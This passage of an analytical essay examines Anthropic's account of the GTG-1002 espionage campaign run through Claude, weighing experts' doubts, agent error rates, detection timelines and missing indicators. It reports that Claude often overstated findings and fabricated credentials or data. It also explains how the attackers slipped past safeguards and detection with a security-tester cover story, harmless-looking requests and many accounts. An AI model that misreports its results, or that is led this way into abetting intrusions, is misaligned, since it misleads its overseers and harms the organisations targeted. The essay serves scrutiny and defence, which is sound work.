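Several outside experts thought Anthropic had understated the human role. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and described the operation as "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She argued that chaining the phases of an attack without human validation was still difficult, and that existing frameworks and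 scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated.

Anthropic had already conceded part of this. Klein told CyberScoop that "you still need a human operator" and that this was why the company had called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Mitrokotsa's description of an AI working between human checks is close to Anthropic's own, but they disagree about how much the checks involved, and the published material doesn't show who is right. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said outsiders still didn't know, among other things, how often humans intervened.

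Anthropic's own account gives some reason to suspect that its figures for human time are too low. Graham testified that operators had to spend more time validating Claude's claims, because it sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened. Two to ten minutes is enough to read and approve a report, but it is not much time to check independently that an exploit works, and twenty minutes is very little time to judge the contents of a stolen database. The operators may often have approved results without checking them, or they may have done their checking outside the reviews that Anthropic timed, in which case the human share of the time was higher than the examples suggest.

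Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, objected more broadly in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refusing to believe that attackers could get more cooperation from these models than anyone else could. His objection covered both Claude's compliance and its reliability, and the operators' pose as security testers explains the compliance better than the reliability.

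Other experts thought the division of labour mattered more than the exact percentage. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, told TechRadar that the attacker appeared to have used existing tools and replaced the person who would normally run them with an AI agent. He thought defenders would face nothing new but would have much less time to notice it. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks trivial and said the worrying part was how much the AI directed the sequence.

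Later cases have weakened the argument that AI could not chain the stages of an attack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its report, often through several agents working together. Those cases date from December 2025 onwards, so they cannot show how much of the chaining Claude did for GTG-1002 and how much the operators had written into their framework.

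## How errors and failed intrusions reduced the useful speed

The request rate includes requests that produce useless passwords as well as those that produce working ones. A useless password also takes up an operator's time if Claude reports it as a success. How much this slowed the campaign depends on how often Claude was wrong.

### What Claude got wrong

Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. It also presented some information as a critical discovery when it was publicly available.

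Anthropic described these errors more severely in its full report than in its web summary. In the report, it wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". In the summary, it wrote only that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or passed off public information as secret. Both describe outright invention as occasional, but only the report mentions that exaggeration was frequent. Neither gives a number, so "frequently" could mean one claim in ten or more than half.

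Anthropic did not explain why Claude reported credentials that failed, but another AI agent made a similar mistake in a controlled test. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and security professionals on the same university network. One agent, ARTEMIS, reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server had returned the standard code for a successful request. The login had failed and the server had sent the agent back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed immediately.

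A password that doesn't work is usually quick to detect, because someone can try it, but it wastes more time if Claude has already planned several steps around it. Public information that Claude labels as secret is harder to catch, because someone who knows the subject has to read it and look for it elsewhere. The attack framework had a separate channel for confirming that an exploit worked, but Anthropic described no comparable check on whether a document was secret.

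The operators also couldn't tell in advance which claims were false. Anthropic wrote that they had to validate all of them, so the false claims delayed use of the true ones.

### Calculating useful tempo

A simple measure of useful tempo divides the number of verified results by the total time spent on getting and checking them:

$$U = \frac{V}{M + C}$$

Here $V$ is the number of verified results, $M$ is machine time and $C$ is checking time. Suppose an agent makes $r$ claims an hour, a share $p$ of them are true, and each takes $c$ hours to check. One hour of machine time then yields $rp$ true claims and $rc$ hours of checking, so:

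$$U = \frac{rp}{1 + rc}$$

The two agents below are invented for illustration. Neither is an estimate of GTG-1002's performance, which would require counts that Anthropic has not published.

| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per hour | 60 | 10 |
| Share that are true | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Checking time per claim | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Verified results from one hour of running | 12 | 8 |
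| Total time, including checking | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Verified results per hour | 3 | 5.3 |

The fast agent makes six times as many claims as the slow one but yields fewer verified results per hour. Making it faster would barely help, because as $r$ grows, $U$ approaches $p/c$. For the fast agent that limit is four results an hour, which the slow agent already exceeds.

An operator could save time by checking claims while the agent keeps running. One full-time checker would then get four results an hour from the fast agent and eight from the slow one. Three checkers would get twelve an hour from the fast agent, but checking the slow agent's output would take only half of one person's time. A group that uses AI to save labour would probably prefer the slow agent.

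Checking has limited the pace of Anthropic's own search for software flaws. Project Glasswing, which the company launched in April 2026, uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities so that maintainers can fix them. Nearly five months later, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the project's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which 2,736, or 10.5 percent, had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and quoted Anthropic's explanation that "human triage and review is the rate limiting step". Intruders can check less carefully because they don't have to give anyone an accurate report, and in Anthropic's timed examples the operators spent only minutes on each review.

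### How often security agents report false findings

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) is the closest test to the campaign in time and software, and appeared in the same month that Anthropic detected the campaign. Researchers at Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran the two agents on 11 open-source web applications and checked all 445 reported flaws by hand. Of Claude Code's 330 findings, 46 (14 percent) were real, compared with 21 of Codex's 115 (18 percent). The results also varied between runs. Three identical searches of one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

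The error rate in the GTG-1002 campaign was probably lower than 86 percent, because Semgrep's agents reported flaws from reading source code, while Claude could try an attack on a live system and see what happened.

Lin and colleagues' test was more like the campaign in this respect. Ten professionals each worked for up to ten hours on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers ran two versions of the ARTEMIS agent for 16 hours and scored only the first ten hours. Each version submitted 11 findings, and 82 percent of one version's findings and 55 percent of the other's were valid. For three other agent set-ups, the valid shares were 57, 57 and 80 percent. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings, and the other two had valid shares of 83 and 75 percent.

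The two versions of ARTEMIS produced so few findings that the gap between them is only three submissions. The comparison with people is more informative, particularly because a component of ARTEMIS tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it, so the system's false findings had already passed an automatic check.

Tests in 2026 found fewer errors, though still a substantial number. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, gave three agent systems only the web addresses of three practice applications with a total of 108 known flaws. About 81 percent of Claude Code's findings were real. On one application, some runs kept adding false findings after the number of real ones began to level off, so running the agent for longer there mostly gave people more to check.

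An agent can also be wrong about whether it has finished. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, compared 13 open-source attack frameworks on exercises in which the agent must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove that it got in. Eight of the frameworks reported a false flag at least once, sometimes because the agent mistook other encoded text for the flag. This count isn't an error rate, since a framework that reported one false flag counts the same as one that reported many. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded may abandon an attack that would have worked, and the formula above leaves this out.

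### Newer models and automatic checks

Newer models make fewer false claims. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), 71 percent of the findings from Claude Opus 4.8 and 69 percent of those from GPT-5.5 were real. If the 2025 and 2026 figures applied to the same work, an operator who spent a fixed time on each claim would confirm about five times as many real findings per hour as with Claude Code in 2025. But Semgrep used different code in 2026 and tuned its instructions carefully, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the newer models. They also found only 13 and 9 percent of the known flaws, which matters less to an intruder, who may need only one, than to a defender, who needs to find them all.

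The best published figure comes from Project Glasswing, where outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 flaws that the Claude Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent were high or critical. The model was much less reliable in judging a flaw's severity than its existence, which seems similar to the overstated findings of 2025. Garrity found a similar gap in a smaller set of findings, where Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and the software's maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

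Garrity also doubted Anthropic's overall accuracy figure, by then 91.4 percent, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence of false findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "withdrawn" can simply mean that someone edited an entry and it received a new identifier. But the same page shows that the accuracy figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, so it overstates how many findings were useful.

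Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, had a worse experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that he and his security team spent hours checking five vulnerabilities that Mythos had reported, and confirmed one. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate measured on 1,752, but a high request rate does not account for the time such checking takes.

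Automatic checks help most when they test a claim against the real system, and review by more agents does not replace such a test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some assigned to argue against the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Practical tests can mislead too. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications and confirmed them by attacking copies they had set up themselves. The researchers checked by hand and found that some of the attacks worked only in the test set-up, because the agents had missed settings that differ in real use.

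An intruder who tests against the live target avoids that problem. Automatic checks should therefore do more to weed out passwords that don't work and false reports of break-ins than to correct mistakes about the value of stolen data, which can't be tested against the target's systems.

### What the low success count means

Most of the campaign's attempts produced no confirmed intrusion. If four attempts succeeded, the figure VentureBeat also gave, the success rate was about 13 percent. The true number of successes could be higher, because Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could validate and could see only the group's use of Claude.

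The low success rate may mean that Claude was not very good at breaking in, and its false findings give some support to that explanation. But the targets included government agencies and large technology companies, which are presumably harder to breach than most organisations. Anthropic was also banning accounts while it investigated, which may have ended some attempts before they could succeed. Anthropic's report does not record how far each attempt got or why it ended, so readers cannot separate these explanations. There is also no result from a human team against the same thirty targets, so it is hard to call 13 percent good or bad.

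*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut the claim of newly dangerous capabilities. On this view, Claude's speed hardly matters because most of its fast work failed. The article also suggested that Claude might have hallucinated the information it supposedly stole. That may be true of some items, but Anthropic confirmed that some intrusions succeeded.

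The reply is that a low success rate can still pay if attempts are cheap and can run in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

An attacker with a 2 percent chance of breaking into each of thirty targets has a 45 percent chance of getting into at least one. That chance rises to 79 percent if the success rate is 5 percent, and to nearly 99 percent if it is 13 percent.

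In Lin and colleagues' study, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for 16 hours, or about $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional tester. If an attempt on one organisation also cost $291, a group that succeeded once in every 7.5 attempts would pay about $2,200 in model fees per success. That excludes the cost of the people and the framework, but it is very little for access to a large company. ARTEMIS also ran up to eight sub-agents at once and could assign one to each promising lead, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. A sceptical analyst quoted about the campaign in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, likewise accepted that AI would let attackers "reach a greater scale".

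The argument works best for intruders who care little which target they breach. A criminal willing to extort any company can ignore 26 failures, but a spy ordered to breach a particular ministry can't make up for failing there by getting into a chemical manufacturer.

Besides adding to model fees, each failed attempt gives somebody another chance to notice the operation. Anthropic wrote that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. GTG-1002's attempts were not independent in the way the formula assumes, because they all relied on Claude, and Anthropic could act against all of them once it noticed the pattern.

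## How long the campaign ran before it was stopped

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, then spent ten days tracing and banning the accounts. The group may have kept some access to Claude for up to 24 days after that first activity, and one remark by Klein could mean the operation ran longer.

### From the first attack to disclosure

Anthropic dated the detection only to "mid-September". If it happened on 15 September 2025, the timeline looks roughly like this.

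| Event | Date | Days from detection |
|---|---|---|
| First offensive activity Anthropic could confirm | 1 September or later | Up to 14 before |
| Detection | About 15 September | 0 |
| End of the ten-day investigation | About 25 September | 10 |
| Public disclosure | 13 November | 59 |

The two-week figure comes from Graham's written testimony. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript of his spoken testimony, a misplaced full stop makes it seem that the attackers started after Anthropic had detected them. Seth Magaziner, a congressman from Rhode Island, later said he understood that detection had taken about two weeks, "give or take", and asked why it took so long. Graham explained why detection was difficult but neither confirmed nor corrected the number. "Within two weeks" is an upper limit, so detection may have taken only a few days. Lee, whose argument assumed the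 full two weeks, still called the detection fast for such a complex case.

The operation's start date is also unclear. The operators had to build their framework before they could attack anyone, and Anthropic may not have been able to confirm their earliest attempts. Klein told CyberScoop that the group appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday "in the midst of the operation". But China had no nationwide public holiday between 2 June 2025, when the Dragon Boat holiday ended, and 1 October, when the National Day holiday began. Klein may have meant 3 September, when Beijing held a large military parade, but that was not a general day off. Otherwise, the group was active either before the summer or into October. Earlier activity could easily have been preparation, but activity in October would suggest that the bans took longer to work than Anthropic's account implies.

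Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, without waiting to understand the whole operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page puts attribution before disruption in its outline of the team's normal process, but there are good reasons to be flexible about the order. Waiting to ban an account gives investigators more to study and avoids alerting the operators, but it also lets the intrusions continue. Anthropic hasn't published daily ban counts, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the activity fell.

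Banning an account also doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, especially if the intruder has left a hidden account there or passed the access to another team. The victims had to shut the intruders out themselves, and they could do so only once they knew about the breach. Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" during the ten days, but gave no dates. An organisation breached on the first day could have waited more than three weeks for a warning.

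### Why detection took days

Graham told Magaziner that the private network, the harmless-looking tasks and the attackers' claim to be security testers had all helped to hide the attack. In its full report, Anthropic wrote that this claim let the group go unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, but that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection".

Magaziner thought that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. But defenders routinely make the same request, so flagging every one would mostly catch defenders doing legitimate work.

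A simple model shows how a pattern can give away an attacker when no single task does. Suppose a task is $r$ times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at $O_0$, then after $n$ tasks they are:

$$O_n = O_0 \, r^n$$

If the odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at 1 to 100,000, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary user to request each task, one task moves the odds only to about 1 to 83,000. After 64 tasks, the account is more likely than not to belong to an attacker. But if the group spreads those tasks over 20 accounts, each account has only three or four, and its odds are still roughly 1 to 56,000. Anthropic would have to link the accounts to see the pattern, and the private network made that harder.

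These numbers are invented, and the model treats each task as independent evidence. It also compares attackers with ordinary users. Professional security testers do much the same tasks as attackers, so if they were the comparison group, $r$ would be close to 1 and counting tasks would hardly help to tell the two apart. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a supposed testing firm targeting government agencies in several countries at once.

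Graham told Morgan Luttrell, a congressman from Texas, that automated measures had triggered a human investigation. His written testimony mentions classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as suspicious and harmless, and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or code. He did not specify which system triggered the investigation. The investigators then used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

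Anthropic could already stop some operations automatically. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes a case study headed "Auto-disruption of a North Korean malware distribution campaign". With GTG-1002, people still had to work out which accounts belonged together and whom the group had attacked. Luttrell asked what would happen if AI could run attacks without people while defenders still needed people to find them. Graham said he was very optimistic about using AI for defence, but did not estimate how much it could shorten an investigation like this one.

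### When speed gives an attacker away

Whether speed helps an attacker depends on what triggers detection. If a detector adds up suspicious tasks, as in the model above, a fast group is caught sooner but has done as much work by then as a slow one. If the detector responds to an unusually high rate of tasks, the slow group may escape detection altogether. Once people have to investigate, the fast group has the advantage because it can do more damage during the investigation.

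Anthropic's phrase "the sustained nature of the attack" fits a detector that counts total tasks or one that reacts to a sustained high rate. Either way, the volume of work that let a few operators attack thirty organisations probably helped expose them. The group could have lowered that risk by working more slowly, but it would have reached fewer targets in the same time.

Request volume alone is a poor sign of an attack, though. A detector that looked only for heavy use would flag many honest programmers and miss a careful intruder. Guru and colleagues similarly found that the highest-risk actors "are not always the loudest or the most prolific", although their evidence concerns attack techniques rather than requests per second.

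Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that the attackers "did want to be seen". She argued that a Chinese state group that wanted to stay hidden would have built its own system rather than use Claude. If she is right, the time Anthropic took to find them is a poor measure of how well it could find attackers who were trying to hide. But the private network, the many accounts and the cover story were a lot of effort for a group that wanted attention. It seems more likely that the attackers accepted some risk of discovery so they could use a better model.

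Graham argued in his written testimony that Anthropic could detect the operators only because they had to use its systems. If a group ran an equally capable model on its own machines, he wrote, no model provider could notice the pattern. He used this point to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

### How much work fits into two weeks

In Anthropic's two timed examples, Claude's work took three to ten hours in total. Two weeks of the operators' office hours come to about 90 hours, enough for 9 to 30 cycles of that length in each line of work. This estimate is only illustrative, because it leaves out reviews and waiting time and assumes each cycle begins as soon as the last one ends.

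Even so, the campaign did not need an extraordinary pace. At three to ten hours each, thirty targets would take 90 to 300 hours of Claude's time. One line of work could cover them all in two weeks at three hours per target, and four lines could at ten hours per target. Failed attempts might have ended sooner or taken longer because of repeated tries, so the real total could be well outside 90 to 300 hours. With ten lines running throughout, the group would have had time for 90 to 300 cycles, three to ten times the number of targets Anthropic reported.

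The ten days of investigation included six to eight working days, depending on the day they began. Any line that Anthropic had not yet cut off could have completed another 5 to 24 cycles in that time.

Detection would have to be much faster to save the first victim than to limit the number of victims. If Anthropic had needed one week instead of two, each line would have had time for 4 to 15 cycles. Anthropic would have had to act within about a working day to stop the first database theft, and within one to four hours to prevent the first foothold. That would leave little time for a person to investigate, so the safeguard would have to block the work automatically.

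### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse during and after the campaign. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. The last of these addresses the weakness the group had exploited most directly, but much of this work was unfinished in November 2025.

Guru and colleagues reported that by June 2026 Anthropic had updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk actors and expanded its use of probes, which are typically small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Nine months after detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic was still developing signals for multi-step autonomous execution, for an AI's own decisions to change direction during an attack, and for operations that use tools through MCP. GTG-1002's methods were close to these.

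Anthropic had also introduced real-time safeguards on its most capable models. These block individual requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, before the model does the work, which avoids the delay of an investigation. However, they check each request separately, and GTG-1002 had designed its requests to look harmless individually. They might have stopped a request that openly described bulk theft, but they would have been less likely to stop a request to check which services a server was running.

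Anthropic now also sends riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals continue that work. An intruder can no longer rely only on the cover story that the work is a security test, and would have to pass the verification or steal access from someone who had. That is harder than making up an employer in a prompt.

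### Whether detection has become faster

There is little public evidence that the time to detection has changed. Neither the June 2026 study nor the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 gives the time from first offensive activity to detection, so there is no later figure to compare with the two weeks.

Some operations in the September report lasted longer than that. One attacker used a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a paid AI service, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. These durations are not how long Anthropic took to detect the operations. Stolen keys make detection harder because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. In the month-long campaign, the hacker rotated the keys and mixed the malicious traffic with the key owners'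 normal use. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases for the report, and an operation it stopped within an hour would be less likely to be included.

Most encouragingly, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. Safeguards that prevent an attack are better than quick detection. But attackers had less opportunity to use these newer models, and Anthropic had initially withheld Mythos Preview from the wider public. Anthropic might also have missed some misuse.

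Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of their study to 56 percent in the second. They thought better detection might explain some of the increase. If so, Anthropic was recognising more of the dangerous accounts, but not necessarily sooner. To show that detection had become faster, Anthropic would have to publish the time from the first confirmed attack to the first ban for every operation it stopped, including the uneventful ones.

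## What outsiders can check, and the doubts about the claims

Outsiders can't check the speed figures directly, because the logs behind them belong to Anthropic. But they can work out how well those logs could support each claim, which varies a good deal.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see only the attackers' use of Claude, but its logs should be good evidence for the request rate and the hours Claude spent on a task.

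The time operators spent is harder to assess. Anthropic could tell from logs when Claude delivered its findings and when the next instruction arrived, but not what the operator did in between. The first timed example gives two to ten minutes. If that is the whole gap, it includes any time the findings sat unread, and the operator must have been near the computer. If it is only the time spent reading, Anthropic must have estimated it.

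Anthropic could see the victims' systems only through what reached Claude. Raw output from a tool that had queried a stolen database is decent evidence of a break-in, but Claude's own claim to have broken in is not, because Claude often overstated its findings. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" a handful of intrusions but did not explain how. It may have read the tool output or heard back from organisations it had notified.

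| Claim | What Anthropic had to go on | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Peak request rate | Its own logs | The logs and a definition of "request" |
| Hours of work by Claude | Its own logs | Times from the logs or from a victim's network |
| A handful of intrusions | Tool results, possibly victims' replies | A victim's account |
| Access handed to other teams | Evidence it did not describe | An investigation inside a victim's network |
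| 80 to 90 percent of tactical work | A judgement based on logs | A definition and a count of steps |
| Work of a ten-person team | A preliminary estimate | A comparable operation run by people |
| Chinese state sponsorship | Network evidence, targets, behaviour and undisclosed material | Another investigator's findings |

The time from start to useful result matters most to defenders. Measuring it requires both the logs, which could show when Claude reported a result, and confirmation that the result was real.

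### Whether anyone else has confirmed the campaign

As of December 2026, no victim, government or other security company appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence, which leaves the public with Anthropic as the only source. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because organisations rarely disclose that spies have stolen their secrets, and only a few of these targets were breached.

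Some official documents that look like independent sources rely on Anthropic's account. The House Committee on Homeland Security's November letter cited Anthropic's report for its description of the campaign. Members at the December hearing mostly accepted that description, and some went further. Magaziner said that the Chinese government had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country". But Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, which could include American companies but not US agencies.

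The House Committee on Homeland Security transcript also doesn't show that the US government had checked anything. Representative Dale Strong of Alabama asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, and Graham said he wasn't familiar with that. Representative Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma asked which part of the department to thank for working with Anthropic. Graham couldn't name one and offered to follow up.

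Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes some results from the study of 832 banned accounts. Guru and colleagues supplied that analysis, so its inclusion isn't independent confirmation either.

One of the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 has much better support than GTG-1002. Russian-speaking spies had, among other things, tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft had published its own account of that method in July. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked the activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with that. So a second company, which did not depend on Claude's logs, had seen part of the same operation, while nothing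 comparable has appeared for GTG-1002.

### The missing indicators of compromise

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained the day after publication that the report contained no indicators of compromise and therefore nothing that defenders could act on. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an attack, such as the network address it came from or the signature of a file it left behind. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that an organisation that finds these traces in its own records can infer that the same campaign hit it. Without them, other organisations had no way to tell whether they were victims. Murray contrasts the report with a recent publication by the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign counterparts that gave detailed indicators of Chinese state espionage.

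Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to make them public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

Private sharing partly answers the complaint about protection. Anthropic could warn the organisations it saw in Claude's logs. But if the group had also attacked others from the same machines without using Claude, those victims would need the indicators to find out, and many would have had no sharing agreement with Anthropic. Private sharing does very little to answer the complaint about verification. The recipients could in principle contradict Anthropic if the indicators were empty or wrong, which is some reassurance, but none appears to have described publicly what it received.

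With published indicators, outsiders could also have tested the speed claims. A victim that recognised the group's addresses could have used its own network records to measure the time from the first scan to the first successful break-in. Even one such timeline would have provided an independent check on the one to four hours in Anthropic's example.

The indicators may have had limited value, because the group hid behind a private network whose addresses it could presumably change, and signatures of open-source tools would also match legitimate security testers. But that is a weak reason to withhold them, particularly as Anthropic had been banning the accounts since September.

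In a September 2026 report, Anthropic did publish indicators for several other cases, including attackers' network addresses and the places where they sent stolen data. Martin reports that security experts largely applauded the report, although it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. These indicators don't verify Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, but their publication suggests that Anthropic has no general objection to releasing such material and that the critics' request in 2025 was reasonable.

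### The missing failures and counts

Jen Easterly, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to see prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points". She also pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which could have been done with standard tools.

A network scan takes about as long whether Claude or a person starts it. Suppose scanners were running for three of Claude's four hours in the first example. A skilled person with the same scanners could be faster or slower only in the remaining hour. Anthropic's figures don't separate the time Claude spent deciding and writing code from the time it spent waiting for tools, so readers can't tell from them how much of the speed came from AI.

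Anthropic's report answers some of Easterly's questions. It describes the kinds of mistakes Claude made, and its diagram of the attack includes, by CyberScoop's count, at least four steps at which a person checks the output or sends Claude back to work. But it gives no figures for how often Claude made mistakes or how often a person intervened.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold prompts that got past Claude's safeguards, or working attack code, because another intruder could reuse them. But an attacker would learn very little from the number of human messages per target, the share of Claude's claims that proved false, or the time of each approval. These figures would also be the most useful for testing the claims about speed and autonomy.

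A security specialist writing as djnn made a longer list of omissions, which The Stack, a technology news site, reprinted. The list included domain names, file signatures, tool names, and a mapping of the attack onto MITRE's catalogue of techniques. Anthropic supplied part of the mapping seven months later. Guru and colleagues found that the group's 30 techniques fell into 13 of the catalogue's 14 broad categories. This is still Anthropic's reading of its own material, because the researchers extracted the techniques from the company's summaries of each account's activity.

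### Whether anything was new

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable by defenders. Anthropic largely agrees. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, and Anthropic wrote in the full report that the operators' own development work went into "integration rather than novel capabilities". But Anthropic considers the orchestration new, meaning the way one AI-driven system carried an intrusion through its successive stages.

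Parts of that were not new either. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentions a publicly available package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, though it still needs a lot of human intervention and expertise. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. CyberScoop, which describes their work, thought the new development was that a state-backed group had used such a system in successful attacks. That claim is narrower and more believable than the claim that this was a new kind of hacking. Murray notes that many tasks in an intrusion resemble ordinary programming, so it would be surprising if a programming agent couldn't do them.

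Before Anthropic's disclosure, the security company Volexity reported in October 2025 that a China-linked group it tracks was using language models. According to The Stack, which quotes Volexity, the evidence included nonsensical decisions and the variety and tempo of the campaigns. Volexity published indicators and cautioned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that tempo "proves" the use of an autonomous model.

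The age of the techniques matters little for speed, because an alarm set off by a familiar scan helps only if somebody acts on it before the intruder moves on. Daniel Card, another security professional and a critic of the report, complained that most organisations can't get the basics right and that intruders still defeat them with simple scripts. He meant this as a reason not to worry about AI, but it also means that an AI agent doesn't need new techniques to get in.

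### Why the risk score is weak support

Anthropic later supported its claim that orchestration was important by citing the group's top score of 100 on the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which Guru and colleagues devised for their study. The mean score was 46.8. The researchers attributed the group's high score to orchestration because it had used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors.

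The score combines three things:

$$R = A + M + I$$

$A$ stands for the actor's threat profile, $M$ for the model's contribution to the harm, and $I$ for the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the whole risk zero. The researchers chose addition so that a case would still stand out if one factor was missing or unclear, for example if someone had built working malware but had no known victim. Adding the factors is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first. The researchers also warn that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

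A total of 100 presumably requires the maximum on all three parts. According to the study, GTG-1002 had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets, so its impact would have been high whether Claude or people had carried out the attacks. If Anthropic's belief that a state backed the group also raised its threat profile, the score partly reflects that belief. Ruling out the number of techniques as an explanation for the score therefore still leaves impact and threat profile as possible explanations, along with orchestration.

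Guru and colleagues tested whether the ranking depended on one input, their rating of each actor's technical skill. When they removed it, the top six actors stayed in the same order. This is a useful check, but the remaining inputs all came from Anthropic's own assessments. The researchers also found a correlation of only 0.27 between the number of techniques and the risk score, which means the number of techniques accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The score may capture something real that counting techniques misses, or it may mainly reflect what Anthropic's investigators already found alarming.

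Outside analysts could help separate these possibilities by scoring the same cases without knowing which one was GTG-1002. Their scores would still not indicate speed, because none of the three parts measures time.

### The charge of marketing

Card called the disclosure a marketing stunt, according to heise online. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When US senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the campaign, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company promotes because they hurt its competitors. LeCun had an interest in the matter too, because Meta released openly downloadable models.

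Anthropic stood to gain from publicising the campaign. Its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence and presents Claude as a tool for doing so. In his testimony, Graham used the campaign to argue for government testing of AI models and for export controls on advanced chips, both of which Anthropic supported.

But a company can profit from a true story. The motive is a reason to want more evidence. Inventing a whole campaign would be very risky, because Anthropic had told the authorities about it and shared indicators with competitors, and Graham described it to Congress under oath. Choosing flattering numbers carries far less risk. Anthropic published a peak request rate instead of an average, two timed examples instead of the times for every target, and a percentage without a definition. In the full report, Anthropic also calls the request rates "physically impossible", which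 is true only of a person typing. Given the marketing charge, readers should doubt these claims most.

Anthropic's record is better evidence for judging its claims than its motives are. The Stack recalls that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, said its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton said he had been writing for a broad, non-expert audience. The mistaken request rate of November 2025 also appeared in the version for general readers. Anthropic corrected it within a day, which counts in its favour, but its popular summaries deserve more caution than its technical reports.

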